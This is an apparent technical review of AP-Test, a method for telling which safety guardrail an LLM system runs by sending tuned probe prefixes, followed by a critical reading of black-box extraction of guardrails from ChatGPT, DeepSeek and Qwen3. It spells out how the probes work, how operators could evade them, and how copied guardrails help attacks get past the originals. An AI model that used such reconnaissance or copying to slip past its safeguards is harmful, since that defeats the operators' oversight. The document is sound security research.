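In the input test, the tester sends the probes as ordinary messages. If the candidate guardrail checks the input, it should block most of them. Otherwise the model should ignore the odd prefix and answer the question.

Yang and colleagues tested this second expectation on Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o without a guardrail. Both models scored 0.00 on the probes for all four candidate guardrails (WildGuard, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 2 and Llama Guard 3), so their safety alignment did not produce refusals that looked like blocks.

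The output test asks the model to repeat the probe, so that an output guardrail will check it in the answer. This works only if the model copies accurately, because a few changed tokens may be enough to make the candidate guardrail accept the text. Yang and colleagues tried five wordings of the request on a separate model, Gemma 2 9B. They compared the copies with the originals using ROUGE-L, which measures how much of a text reappears in the same order and equals 1 for a perfect copy. The scores ranged from 0.88 to 0.96, and they used the wording that scored highest.

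The result still depends somewhat on the model. With WildGuard as the output guardrail, the match score for Llama Guard 3 was 0.12 when the model was Llama 3.1 and 0.01 when it was GPT-4o. Both scores should be close to zero. Yang and colleagues attribute the difference to copying errors.

They recommend running the input test first, and the output test only if the first finds nothing, because a candidate guardrail at the input would stop most probes from reaching the output. Their results don't quite fit this reasoning. A system with Llama Guard 3 at the input and nothing at the output scored 1.00 on the input test, as it should, but 0.00 on the output test. The input guardrail apparently didn't flag the probes when they were part of a request to repeat something.

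This lets the tester use the two tests to tell the positions apart. It also suggests that the probes are sensitive to the text around them. An operator who adds a fixed introduction to every message before the guardrail reads it might accidentally spoil the input test.

### The match score

Let r be the share of the probes that the system refuses, and r_t the share that the candidate flags when the tester queries the downloaded copy directly. The match score is

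MS = (min(r, r_t) / r_t)^λ

Yang and colleagues set λ to 2 and report a match if the score is above 0.5. For a match, the number of probes the system refuses must therefore be more than √0.5, or about 71%, of the number the candidate flags.

Suppose the candidate flags 40 of the 50 probes, so that r_t is 0.80.

| Probes the system refuses | r / r_t | Match score | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.25 | 0.06 | no match |
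| 28 | 0.70 | 0.49 | no match |
| 29 | 0.725 | 0.53 | match |
| 40 | 1.00 | 1.00 | match |
| 50 | 1.25, capped at 1 | 1.00 | match |

The number of refusals needed for a match depends on how many probes the candidate guardrail flags. If it flags 49, the system must refuse 35. If it flags only 33, 24 refusals are enough, and a system that refused half of all prompts would match.

The exponent λ has no effect on how the test ranks systems. Setting λ to 1 and the threshold to 0.71 would give the same verdicts, but squaring makes near misses look more distant. With Llama 3.1 as the model, Llama Guard 3 scored 0.44 as an output guardrail on the probes for Llama Guard 2, against a threshold of 0.5. Without squaring, the score would be 0.66 against a threshold of 0.71. With 50 probes, at most three more refusals would have produced a false match.

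The score is calculated from the candidate alone, and Yang and colleagues present it as a way to decide without consulting other guardrails. However, the 0.5 threshold is a convention, and the evidence that it is a good one comes from trying the probes on ten guardrails, most of which were not the candidate. In that respect, AP-Test resembles ProFLingo more than Yang and colleagues suggest. A tester still benefits from not having to repeat the comparison for each new system, provided that the untested guardrails behave like the tested ones.

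### Removing the safety scorer or the questions

The best evidence for L3 comes from an ablation, an experiment that removes one part of a method to see what it contributes. Yang and colleagues built probes for Llama Guard 3 with β at zero, so that the safety scorer had no influence. A system with Llama Guard 3 refused all of them, but a system with WildGuard refused 86%. The candidate's own rate, r_t, was 0.98. The match score for the WildGuard system was therefore

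(0.86 / 0.98)² ≈ 0.77

Without the safety scorer, AP-Test would have reported Llama Guard 3 in the WildGuard system, which didn't have it. With the standard settings, which include the scorer, the WildGuard system refused only 4% of the probes and the Llama Guard 3 system refused 66%. The scorer reduced the share of probes that the Llama Guard 3 system refused, but it made identification more reliable by widening the gap between the two systems from 14 percentage points to 62.

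The objective L levelled off after about 50 rounds of changes to the prefixes, but the gap between the two systems' refusal rates kept widening. The Llama Guard 3 system's rate kept rising and reached 0.62 by round 160, while the WildGuard system's fell. A tester who stopped when L stopped improving would have had noticeably worse probes.

In a second ablation, Yang and colleagues built probes for Llama Guard 3 without the ordinary questions, and then with two other sets of 50, one drawn from the public Alpaca dataset and one written by GPT-5.2. The table gives the share of probes that systems with four different input guardrails refused.

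| Input guardrail in the system | No questions | ProFLingo questions | Alpaca questions | GPT-5.2 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (the candidate) | 0.92 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.72 |
| WildGuard | 0.94 | 0.04 | 0.02 | 0.04 |
| Llama Guard | 0.98 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The test works with any of the three sets of questions but fails without one. Two of the wrong guardrails flagged more of the bare prefixes than the candidate did. If r_t was also about 0.92 for these probes, Llama Guard 2 would score 0.72 and the other two would score 1.00, so all three would be false matches.

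Yang and colleagues describe removing only the questions, so L3 was presumably still in force, yet WildGuard flagged 94% of the texts. A low risk score from the safety scorer, a hate speech classifier, was evidently not enough to make them acceptable to other guardrails. The ordinary question seems to account for much of a prompt's acceptability, perhaps because it gives a guardrail something recognisably harmless to judge.

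### When a system refuses everything

The match score rises with every refusal, whatever the reason, until r reaches r_t. A system that refuses everything therefore scores 1.00 for every candidate.

Such systems can be ordinary. The operator of the online shop may have told its support agent to discuss only orders and refunds. The agent would then decline to say where the sun rises, with or without an odd prefix, and a tester using AP-Test would conclude that the shop runs whichever candidate guardrail they tried, such as WildGuard or Llama Guard 3.

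The tester could expose this mistake by sending the 50 questions without their prefixes, as a baseline, and seeing whether the agent answers. Mindgard's procedure for detecting guardrails begins with harmless prompts for a similar reason, but AP-Test's score uses a baseline of zero for every system.

A baseline of ordinary questions doesn't help if the system answers those and refuses only odd-looking text. Some operators may use a perplexity filter, which rejects text that a language model predicts too poorly. Tuned prefixes tend to have high perplexity because they don't read like normal language. Gubri and colleagues name such a filter as a possible defense against TRAP. It would block the prompt, so the model would never return the chosen number and the tester would fail to identify it. In AP-Test, where a refusal counts as evidence for the candidate guardrail, the same filter would lead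 the tester to identify a candidate that isn't there.

A model could cause this error without any filter. If it asks the user to rephrase a garbled message, and the tester counts that as a refusal, the score rises. Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o evidently didn't do this often enough to matter, but other models might.

The score also leaves out some information the tester already has. In the example with 50 probes, the candidate flags 40 and accepts 10, so a system that runs an identical copy should answer those 10. If the system refuses them as well, something other than the candidate must be refusing at least some messages, yet the score is still 1.00. Comparing the responses probe by probe would reveal this without extra queries. However, the check is weak when the candidate flags nearly every probe. If it flags 49 of 50, there is only one probe that the system should answer.

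Probe-by-probe comparison also works less well for derivatives of a guardrail, because their verdicts will differ from the original's on some texts. For example, Aegis Permissive scored 0.81 on the probes for Llama Guard, so it refused about 90% as many probes as Llama Guard flags. A total count still works despite such differences, which may be one reason to prefer it.

### Probes for other guardrails as controls

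A better control is a text that looks just as odd as the probe but shouldn't trigger the candidate guardrail. Probes for other guardrails can serve this purpose. Yang and colleagues used each of their four sets of probes to test for its own candidate, but a system's scores across the sets can also be read together as a profile. These are the scores from the input test on Llama 3.1, with a last row that follows from the formula.

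| Input guardrail in the system | WildGuard probes | Llama Guard probes | Llama Guard 2 probes | Llama Guard 3 probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aegis Defensive | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Aegis Permissive | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.05 | 0.16 | 0.22 | 1.00 |
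| ShieldGemma (three sizes), GPT-4o as guardrail, or none | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| A filter that rejects all odd text | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A tester who tried only the Llama Guard 3 probes could not distinguish Llama Guard 3 from the filter. Trying all four sets makes the difference obvious, because Llama Guard 3 scores at most 0.22 on the other three. The shop agent that discusses only orders would also score 1.00 on all four sets, so testing with all of them catches both kinds of false match.

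The control can enter the score itself. Yang and colleagues' full formula subtracts zero from both refusal rates, because zero is the lowest rate possible. An earlier version of their paper accordingly calls the score a "normalized distance", meaning the distance from a system that refuses nothing. A tester who has measured the refusal rate c on control probes could subtract that instead:

MS = ((min(r, r_t) − c) / (r_t − c))^λ

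Suppose again that the candidate flags 40 of its 50 probes. The system refuses 30 of them, but it also refuses 20 of 50 control probes. The original score is (30/40)² = 0.56, which counts as a match, but the corrected score is (10/20)² = 0.25, which is below the threshold of 0.5. If r is no higher than c, the probes give no evidence that the system uses the candidate. If c is as high as r_t, they cannot show whether it does. Yang and colleagues did not test this variant, so 0.5 may not be the right threshold for it.

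Probes for Llama Guard would be a poor control in a test for Aegis, since Aegis flags them too. Llama Guard 3 is not a derivative of Llama Guard 2, but it flags nearly half as many of the Llama Guard 2 probes as Llama Guard 2 does (the square root of 0.22 is 0.47). Using those probes as the only control would make a real Llama Guard 3 system look less like a match. WildGuard's probes would be a safer choice, because Llama Guard 3 flags few of them.

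Controls also have drawbacks. With four sets of 50 probes, the tester sends the system 200 messages instead of 50, which the operator is more likely to notice. The tester also needs the weights of the other guardrails to build the probes, although the same probes can be reused on many systems. Finally, the method loses some of the independence from other guardrails that Yang and colleagues wanted the match score to provide.

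A control that places the same questions behind random prefixes would take less work and would detect a filter on odd text without requiring any other guardrail. But random prefixes may look less suspicious than tuned ones, in which case the control would miss a guardrail that flags tuned prefixes in general. WildGuard was such a guardrail when Yang and colleagues left out the safety scorer.

A high score on two sets is harder to interpret than a high score on all four. The operator may have placed two guardrails in front of the model, or one guardrail that Yang and colleagues didn't test may flag both sets. The match scores alone can't distinguish these cases, since a refusal looks the same whether one guardrail flagged the probe or two did.

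## How accurate identification is, and where it is untested

In its published trials, AP-Test had an accuracy and an AUC of 1.00 in both the input test and the output test. Yang and colleagues tested for each of their four candidate guardrails in eleven systems built on Llama 3.1 and eleven built on GPT-4o. In each set, ten systems had one guardrail each, all different, and the other had none.

Accuracy is the share of systems for which the verdict was right, with 0.5 as the threshold for a match. The AUC (area under the curve) doesn't depend on a threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen system with the candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen system without it, counting a tie as half. Guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and an AUC of 1.00 means that every system with the candidate scored higher than every system without it.

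Yang and colleagues then put guardrails at both ends of Llama 3.1 and tested for Llama Guard 3. Each end had one of five guardrails or none, which gave 36 combinations, and accuracy was again 1.00. This is good evidence that a guardrail at one end doesn't interfere with the test at the other. It adds less evidence of accuracy than 36 independent results would, because the input test gave the same score whatever was at the output, so the combinations produced only a few different scores.

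### How close the near misses were

Accuracy can be perfect even when the margin between matches and non-matches is narrow. The table gives the lowest match score among systems that had the candidate guardrail or a derivative of it, and the highest score among systems that had neither.

| Candidate | Input test, present | Input test, absent | Output test, present | Output test, absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
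| WildGuard | 1.00 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Llama Guard | 0.81 | 0.16 | 0.92 | 0.32 |
| Llama Guard 2 | 1.00 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.44 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.19 |

The input test for WildGuard has a very wide margin, but the output test for Llama Guard 2 has a much narrower one because the Llama Guard 3 system nearly passed it.

In both tests, Llama Guard 3 also came closest to a false match for WildGuard and for Llama Guard. It may be more inclined than the others to flag odd-looking text. If so, a guardrail with a slightly stronger tendency would cross the threshold for an unrelated candidate. ShieldGemma and GPT-4o scored 0.00 on everything, so they add easy successes to the total.

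### What eleven systems can show

WildGuard was in one of the eleven systems, so someone who sent no probes and always answered "absent" would have been right about the other ten, an accuracy of 0.91.

The AUC is harder to inflate, since giving every system the same score yields 0.5. But when only one system has the candidate, an AUC of 1.00 means that this system ranked first of eleven, which would happen by chance one time in eleven. The results for all four candidates together are much stronger evidence. Llama Guard counts as present in three systems, because Aegis Defensive and Aegis Permissive derive from it, and those three would take the top three places by chance one time in 165. All four rankings would be perfect by chance only about one time in 220,000, so AP-Test clearly separates these guardrails from one another.

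How often it would be wrong about other systems is much less certain. If the true error rate is *p*, the probability of no errors in eleven independent trials is

(1 − *p*)¹¹

A method with an error rate *p* of about 24% would still have a 5% chance of being right about all eleven systems.

The trials also limit the false match rate more tightly than the miss rate. Pooling the four candidates on one language model gives 38 correct verdicts of "absent" and 6 of "present". By the same calculation, the false match rate could be as high as 8% and the miss rate as high as 39%. Adding the GPT-4o systems hardly tightens these limits, because their input scores were identical to those on Llama 3.1. The limits also assume that the trials are independent and that the guardrails are a fair sample of those in use, but the same ten guardrails recur for every candidate, and Yang and colleagues picked them.

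The six verdicts of "present" are weaker evidence than they look. In four of them, the system ran the same guardrail that Yang and colleagues had used to build the probes. An input guardrail with the same weights and settings as the tester's copy should flag the same texts, so a score of 1.00 is nearly guaranteed. It does confirm that a tester can detect blocks from the language model's replies. Only the two Aegis systems test whether the probes can identify a guardrail that differs from the tester's copy.

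### When a match is probably wrong

The chance that a match is correct depends on how common the candidate guardrail is, as well as on the test.

Suppose AP-Test detects the candidate in 95% of the systems that have it (its sensitivity) and correctly finds no match in 95% of those that don't (its specificity). Suppose also that 5% of online shops use the candidate. Of 2,000 shops, 100 have it, and the test finds 95 of them. Of the 1,900 that don't, the test wrongly reports a match in 5%, which is also 95. A match is therefore right only half the time. In general:

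P(present | match) = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

For a match to be right nine times in ten at 5% prevalence, the false match rate would have to be about 0.56% instead of 5%. Showing a rate that low with 95% confidence would take tests on about 540 unrelated systems without one false match. Nobody knows the prevalence of any of these guardrails, but with dozens of open and proprietary products available, a guess of 5% is not unreasonably low for most of them.

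Other clues can make a match much more reliable. If a tester already has reason to think that 30% of systems like this one use the candidate guardrail, the same match is right 89% of the time. Repeating the same probes helps little because the most likely errors are systematic. For example, an agent that declines garbled text will decline it again. Control probes are more useful because they can reveal the cause of such errors.

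Testing for more guardrails makes a false match more likely. If four independent tests, each for a different guardrail, have a 5% false match rate, a system with none of those guardrails will still match at least one 19% of the time.

Research on language models shows the same effect. *CAPTA* (Yan, Huang and Duan, 2026) identifies the model behind an agent by asking it multiple-choice questions with no right answer, such as which color of the rainbow to pick, and comparing its choices with those of known models. With 5 models in its reference set, the method recognized 95.5% of models outside the set as unknown. With 20, it recognized only 79.7%. Requiring a closer match raised that to 94.5% but lowered correct identification of the known models from 98.6% to 89.8%. AP-Test's threshold of 0.5 involves the same kind of trade-off, and eleven systems are too few to show which threshold best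 balances the two kinds of error.

### What counts as the same guardrail

Whether a verdict is right also depends on whether the tester counts derivatives of the candidate as matches. Yang and colleagues do, so they count both versions of Aegis, which scored between 0.81 and 1.00, as correct matches for Llama Guard.

This is reasonable for Llama Guard's owner, who might want to know whether somebody has built on it. It is less satisfactory for a tester who wants a copy to study. Llama Guard and Aegis Defensive both score 1.00, so these probes cannot distinguish them, and a match identifies a family of guardrails more than a product. The scores also cover only 50 peculiar texts. Two guardrails that treat those texts the same way may well treat ordinary requests differently, and NVIDIA trained Aegis specifically to change some of Llama Guard's decisions.

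The method allows a tester to build probes that Aegis flags and Llama Guard accepts, since the weights of both are public. But this might be difficult, because the probes would have to exploit differences created by a fairly light round of training.

Aegis is also an easy case because NVIDIA left the original weights in place. A company that retrained all the weights on several hundred thousand examples might remove much of the fingerprint. The nearest evidence comes from ProFLingo, where fine-tuned language models gave at most 58% of the chosen wrong answers. If a heavily retrained guardrail flagged 58% of the probes that the original flags, its match score would be 0.34, and AP-Test would report no match.

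An operator can also change a guardrail's behavior without any training. Many guardrails calculate a probability that a text is unsafe, and an operator who wants fewer false alarms can raise the threshold for blocking from 0.5 to 0.8. Yang and colleagues used the default settings throughout. AP-Test's objective gives heavy weight to keeping probes acceptable to the safety scorer, so some probes may score only just above the candidate's default threshold. Raising the threshold could let many of those probes through at once. Lowering it carries less risk of a missed identification, because the extra refusals cannot push the match score above 1, but it may create false matches, since the guardrail will flag more of the probes for other candidates.

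Changing a guardrail's written policy may affect identification less than one would expect. Operators can edit the policy that guardrails such as Llama Guard and ShieldGemma receive in the prompt, but *Domain Generalizable AI Guardrails with Augmented Policy Training* (2026) finds that these models overfit the policies they saw in training and so adapt poorly to new ones. This probably helps the tester, because the behavior that persists under a new policy may include the responses that the probes exploit.

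Related work suggests that changed settings may still reduce accuracy. *Fingerprinting Inference Systems of Large Language Models* (2026) studies how to recognise the software and hardware that run a model. Accuracy dropped substantially when the model was deployed at a temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) that was not in the training data.

Correctly identifying a guardrail does not reveal how it is configured. In *Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (2026), fingerprinting identified which of three language models a system used 76.7% of the time, but it could not detect changes to the prompt, the tools or the retrieved documents, because these leave the model unchanged. With guardrails, a tester also cannot see which text the operator passes to the guardrail, and Zhang and colleagues found that WildGuard's blocks depended almost entirely on that choice. A tester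 who had identified WildGuard and had a local copy could have predicted its blocks from the attacker's wording in only one of their three setups.

### Guardrails and systems that nobody has tried

All four candidates are older open models. They do not include Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard or Prompt Guard, which are likelier choices for a system built in 2026. The method should in principle work on any guardrail whose weights the tester can download, but how well the probes tell guardrails apart has to be tested, and the margins already vary widely among these four.

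Outsiders can't use AP-Test to identify proprietary guardrails such as Microsoft's classifiers, because building its probes requires the candidate's gradients. The trials included GPT-4o as a guardrail, but never as the candidate to be identified. If a shop's agent runs on a platform with a proprietary guardrail, the test can at best report "absent" for every open candidate, which the tester could easily mistake for a system without a guardrail. *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack* (2025) reports results on ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3, but its method copies a guardrail's decisions and, like Mindgard's detection method, doesn't identify the product.

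Rule-based filters also have no gradients, and they often have no name because the operator wrote the rules. Most keyword lists would probably let the probes through. Yang and colleagues did not test rule-based filters, either alone or combined with a guardrail model.

The trials also left out action guardrails. The systems tested consisted of a language model and guardrails that read its input or output, so a checker that reads only tool calls would never have received a probe. Some methods for identifying language models work through tools. *Say Shibboleth* (2026), which tries to recognise the models behind automated attacks, describes one that has an agent copy text into a tool call and identifies the model from how it repairs the failure. No comparable method for identifying guardrails has a known accuracy.

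The questions and probes were in English. A guardrail that supports several languages may react differently to the same question in Turkish, and one with poor Turkish coverage might flag far more or far fewer of the probes.

Finally, the trials included no live commercial system. Testing one is difficult partly because the answers are hard to check. White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) had this problem when they studied five airlines' public chatbots in *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*. The airlines don't disclose their models or system prompts (the operator's standing instructions), so they couldn't score attempts to identify them, and instead tested whether their method could tell that two conversations came from the same airline's assistant. A fair field test of AP-Test would need operators who agree to reveal their guardrails afterwards, or a third party that sets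 up realistic agents and keeps the answers from the tester.

No independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026, five months after the final version of Yang and colleagues' paper. TrustAIRLab's public code release leaves out the full checkpoints and the large logs, so anyone replicating the work has to generate new probes. This takes more work but makes for a better test, because it would show how much the margins vary between sets of probes.

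### What happens to a fingerprint inside an agent

Researchers have studied how to identify a deployed agent's language model more thoroughly than how to identify its guardrail. Their results are a useful guide to what might weaken a guardrail's fingerprint, if one accounts for the differences between the two.

In *LLMmap* (2024), Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese identified 42 language models with over 95% accuracy from as few as eight queries. In *From Lab to Wild* (2026), Siposova, who works for the security company Lasso, tried the published tool on agents. Siposova used a version that can handle models outside its training set and has a reported accuracy of 81%. The targets were a customer-service chatbot, an email assistant and a research assistant, each run on thirteen models, which makes 39 trials for each of four configurations.

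| Configuration | Exact model | Exact model or right family | Exact model among top five guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 61.5% | 87.2% | 87.2% |
| Ordinary agent | 51.3% | 87.2% | 76.9% |
| Agent that must reply in German | 38.5% | 59.0% | 61.5% |
| Agent with a hardened prompt | 17.9% | 48.7% | 35.9% |

The hardened prompt told the model not to identify itself, to follow a rigid output format and to call a tool on every turn. The model alone and the ordinary agent differ by only four trials out of 39, which could be chance, but the drop under the hardened prompt is too large to be chance. The German result lies in between and is no longer significant after correcting for the number of comparisons.

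The tool reports how far a system's responses are from the best-fitting model and how much better that model fits than the runner-up. Both figures helped distinguish right answers from wrong ones for the model alone and the ordinary agent, but neither did for the other two configurations. With the hardened prompt, seven of the 39 answers were correct, but a tester could not have told which ones.

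Yan and colleagues got much better results. They tested four widely used agents with seven language models each, and identified the model in 94.1% of cases from ten answers and in 99.7% from thirty. The agents were ordinary products without instructions to resist identification, which probably accounts for part of the difference. The method also has the agent choose from a list, and formatting rules affect such a choice less than they affect free text. Still, the agent can affect accuracy considerably. OpenClaw adds a notice that content from outside is untrusted, and with it the accuracy for Claude Sonnet 5 was 67.1% from ten answers and 96.5% from thirty.

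Repeating questions helps identify a language model because its choices vary between attempts, and more attempts average out the noise. A tester can't count on this with a guardrail, which typically gives the same verdict whenever it reads the same text, so AP-Test would need new probes.

Accuracy also depends on the reference that replies are compared with. *AdaptPrint* (2026) tested methods for identifying language models on twelve models under 18 system prompts. The best older method was right 48.1% of the time when its reference fingerprints came from a single general prompt, and 78.2% when they covered the other prompts in the test. *AdaptPrint*'s own method, which adapts its questions to the service and compares the replies in several ways, was right 80.6% and 87.0% of the time under the same two conditions. AP-Test's setup resembles the first condition, because its reference is the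 candidate's rate on the bare probes. A tester who could guess how the operator wraps each message might do better by measuring the candidate on wrapped probes.

The comparison is limited because a system prompt acts directly on the language model and usually not on the input guardrail. Instructions about tone or format cannot change the guardrail's verdict, only what the tester sees afterwards, for example when the model declines a probe as off-topic. The input test should therefore produce fewer misses and more false matches than Siposova's figures might suggest.

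The output test is more vulnerable, because every condition that hurt LLMmap could also stop the model from repeating the probe exactly. An agent that must reply in German may translate the probe, and one that follows a rigid format may shorten it or refuse to repeat it. The output guardrail then never receives the text that would have triggered it. Paraphrasing would probably defeat this test too, although White and colleagues found that their own method for linking conversations tolerates it fairly well. When another model rewrote every reply, the AUC for a single pair of conversations fell by 0.10, but using ten pairs raised it back to 0.94.

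Updates can unintentionally invalidate an identification. To add a newly released language model to their references, Yan and colleagues need 50 new answers to each of 30 questions, which costs roughly $5–17. Their method can also confuse closely related versions. Given ten answers, it mistook Grok 4.5 for Grok 4.6 in 6% of cases. AP-Test's results suggest that guardrails can have the opposite problem, with versions differing so much that an upgrade looks like a removal. Llama Guard 3 accepts most of the input probes for Llama Guard 2, so if an operator upgraded from Llama Guard 2, a tester using the old probes would get a clear "absent" instead of a clear match and might conclude that the operator had removed the guardrail.

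An operator might also change the result on purpose. *FLIPS* (2026) expects agents to remain identifiable even when the software around the model is elaborate, but acknowledges that a provider who recognises the test queries can send them to a different model. A similar evasion would work against AP-Test, because its probes have garbled prefixes that make them easy to recognise. This matters most when guardrail owners use the test to catch companies running their guardrail without permission, as Yang and colleagues suggest, because such a company has a strong reason to let the 50 probe messages through unchecked.

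## Copying a guardrail's decisions without naming it

An outsider who faces a proprietary guardrail, which AP-Test can't identify, can still train a surrogate guardrail to imitate its decisions.

Copying a model by querying it is called model extraction. In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr et al. (2016) used it to copy simple models hosted by BigML and Amazon with near-perfect fidelity. Those services returned a confidence value with each prediction. Extraction remained a threat without these values, which matters for guardrails because a user normally learns only whether a request went through.

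### Being right and being the same

*High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) distinguishes two goals for a copy: accuracy, which means giving the right answer, and fidelity, which means giving the original's answer even when it is wrong. Suppose shop A's guardrail wrongly blocks every message that mentions an expired card. A faithful copy would also block those messages, while an accurate one would let them through, so an outsider could learn about shop A's guardrail only from the faithful copy.

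An attacker also needs fidelity, because a text that gets past a faithful copy is more likely to get past the original. But the same work argues that training a copy on query results is a poor way to reach high fidelity. Researchers still measure capability and fidelity separately. In *Do Defenses Against LLM Extraction Work Across Attacks?*, Liu (2026) scores copies of language models on both.

### How to train a copy of an assistant

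In *Black-Box Guardrail Reverse-engineering Attack*, Yao, Xia and colleagues tried to copy the guardrails of ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Qwen3. To make the copy, they trained Meta's Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on either 3,600 prompts from a jailbreak dataset or 4,200 from a prompt-injection dataset.

In each round, the copy answers a batch of prompts, and the target assistant grades the answers from 0 to 6. Half of the grade is for safety, or for quality if the prompt is harmless, and half is for resemblance to the answer the assistant would have given. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the copy to earn higher grades. Because more queries about cases where the two already agree would add little, a program also picks the prompts on which they differ most, and the copy writes variations and combinations of them for later rounds.

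Yao and colleagues spent less than $85 on queries and report a "rule matching rate" above 0.92. They call the result a high-fidelity copy.

### What the rule matching rate measures

The rule matching rate comes from multiple-choice questions about values, which cover nine philosophical and ethical dimensions, and has little to do with refusals. The figure of 0.92 appears to be an F1 score. For the copies trained on jailbreaks, F1 ranged from 0.93 for DeepSeek to 0.95 for ChatGPT, while accuracy was above 0.90.

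A guardrail that labels messages "safe" or "unsafe" doesn't answer questions about ethics, so the answers that the copy matched must have come from the language model. Many chat models may also give the same answers. If Llama 3.1 agreed with ChatGPT on 90% of the questions before any training, the training added very little. Yao and colleagues report agreement rates only for trained copies, so their results don't show how much the training added.

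In another of their tests, which is closer to a guardrail's job, the copy of ChatGPT had to separate malicious prompts from harmless ones. It classified about 90% of the jailbreak test set correctly. It caught 85% of the malicious prompts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones (the 5% is calculated from the published rates). These figures measure the copy's accuracy against the correct labels, not its agreement with ChatGPT. If ChatGPT were also right 90% of the time, the two could agree on anywhere from 80% to 100% of the prompts, depending on how many mistakes they shared.

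The type of attack in the copy's training data also made little difference. On injections, the ChatGPT copy had an AUC of 0.972 after training on injections and 0.964 after training only on jailbreaks. Yao and colleagues take this as evidence that the extracted knowledge carries over between types of attack. Another possible explanation is that the copy relies on a general ability to recognise malicious prompts, much of which Llama 3.1 had from the start.

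### How far the copies fell short

The clearest evidence against high fidelity is Yao and colleagues' own toxicity scores. They had three judges, including Llama Guard, rate responses from the originals and the copies. These are Llama Guard's scores, where lower means less toxic.

| Target | Jailbreaks, original | Jailbreaks, copy | Injections, original | Injections, copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 0.025 | 0.201 | 0.164 | 0.219 |
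| DeepSeek | 0.114 | 0.277 | 0.151 | 0.239 |
| Qwen3 | 0.054 | 0.294 | 0.213 | 0.253 |

On jailbreaks, the copy of ChatGPT scored eight times as high as ChatGPT. The copies also don't preserve the originals' ranking. Qwen3 gave less toxic responses than DeepSeek, but Qwen3's copy gave more toxic responses than DeepSeek's copy. The same reversal appeared with GPT-4o as the judge.

The copies did better on injections. GPT-4o rated all three as slightly less toxic than their originals, but the other two judges did not. A toxicity score is an average over many prompts, so two systems can have the same score and fail on entirely different prompts.

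The extra attention to disagreements seems to have helped mainly with ChatGPT. Yao and colleagues also ran Knockoff, an older extraction method that takes its queries straight from the training data, with the same kind of reinforcement learning. On jailbreaks, Knockoff's copy of ChatGPT scored 0.254 and theirs scored 0.201. The scores were 0.290 and 0.277 for DeepSeek, and 0.301 and 0.294 for Qwen3.

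### A progress curve that does not fit its formula

Yao and colleagues also plot how quickly the copy approaches the original. Let T be a toxicity score, with T_start for the model before training. Their printed formula is

progress = (T_original − T_start) / (T_copy − T_start)

At first, the copy has barely moved from its starting point, so the denominator is close to zero and the fraction is very large. The fraction then falls towards 1 as the copy improves. The published curve rises instead, from 0.73 after 120 rounds to 1.0 after 600 for ChatGPT on injections, with GPT-4o as the judge.

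The simplest explanation is that they printed the fraction upside down, since the inverted version starts at 0 and reaches 1 when the copy matches the original. That doesn't explain everything, because either version equals 1.0 only when the copy and the original are equally toxic, and their results table gives 0.470 for the copy and 0.528 for ChatGPT. Perhaps they capped the curve at 1, or the curve and the table come from different runs.

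The inverted formula gives a rough estimate of the copy's progress on jailbreaks. The table doesn't include T_start, but 0.32 is a reasonable guess because the worst rival copy scored about that. With that value, the copy would have closed 40% of the gap to ChatGPT, 21% of the gap to DeepSeek and 10% of the gap to Qwen3.

### Guardrail or safety alignment

All three targets were complete assistants, and the experiment doesn't separate a guardrail's block from the model's own refusal. The grades are even harder to attribute to a guardrail, because a safety classifier can't mark an answer out of six. The language model must have produced them, and a guardrail could affect them only by blocking or changing a grading exchange. Yao and colleagues count safety alignment as a guardrail, so by their own definition they did copy one. But their results are not evidence that an outsider can copy a separate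 component hidden behind an assistant.

Other work confirms that safety alignment alone, without a guardrail, can supply everything such a copy needs. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses nearly the same method for defense, training a small classifier on a safe model's responses to predict which queries it refuses. In *Targeting Alignment*, Noirot Ferrand, Beugin and colleagues (2025) go further and argue that alignment embeds a safety classifier inside the model, which they extract.

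Copying an entire language model can also transfer its alignment. In *"Yes, My LoRD." Guiding Language Model Extraction with Locality Reinforced Distillation* (2024), the copies produced markedly less harmful text after extraction on safety datasets. But whether alignment transfers depends on the queries. *Black-Box Behavioral Distillation Breaks Safety Alignment in Medical LLMs* (2025) describes a copy of the medical model Meditron-7B. The copy was trained without any safety examples and could reproduce the original's behavior while diverging from it on safety.

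To copy only the guardrail, an outsider would have to train a surrogate on the guardrail's blocks alone, for instance by keeping only the refusals that carry one of Mindgard's fingerprints. How much this matters depends on the guardrail's share of the refusals. A surrogate trained on every refusal from Zhang and colleagues' system with Llama Guard 3 and Pixtral would mostly imitate the guardrail, but one trained on refusals from the system in which WildGuard couldn't read the image requests would copy only the language model's alignment.

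An attacker who only wants to predict whether the whole system will refuse might not care whether the refusal comes from the model or the guardrail. This matters once the operator replaces either one, because the attacker won't know which part of the copy is out of date.

### Copies of classifiers that anyone can query

Better measurements of fidelity come from hate speech detectors, which outsiders can query without going through a language model. *HateBench* (Shen et al., 2025) copied OpenAI's moderation classifier, Google's Perspective and an open detector called TweetHate. It came ten months before what Yao and colleagues call the first study of black-box guardrail reverse-engineering.

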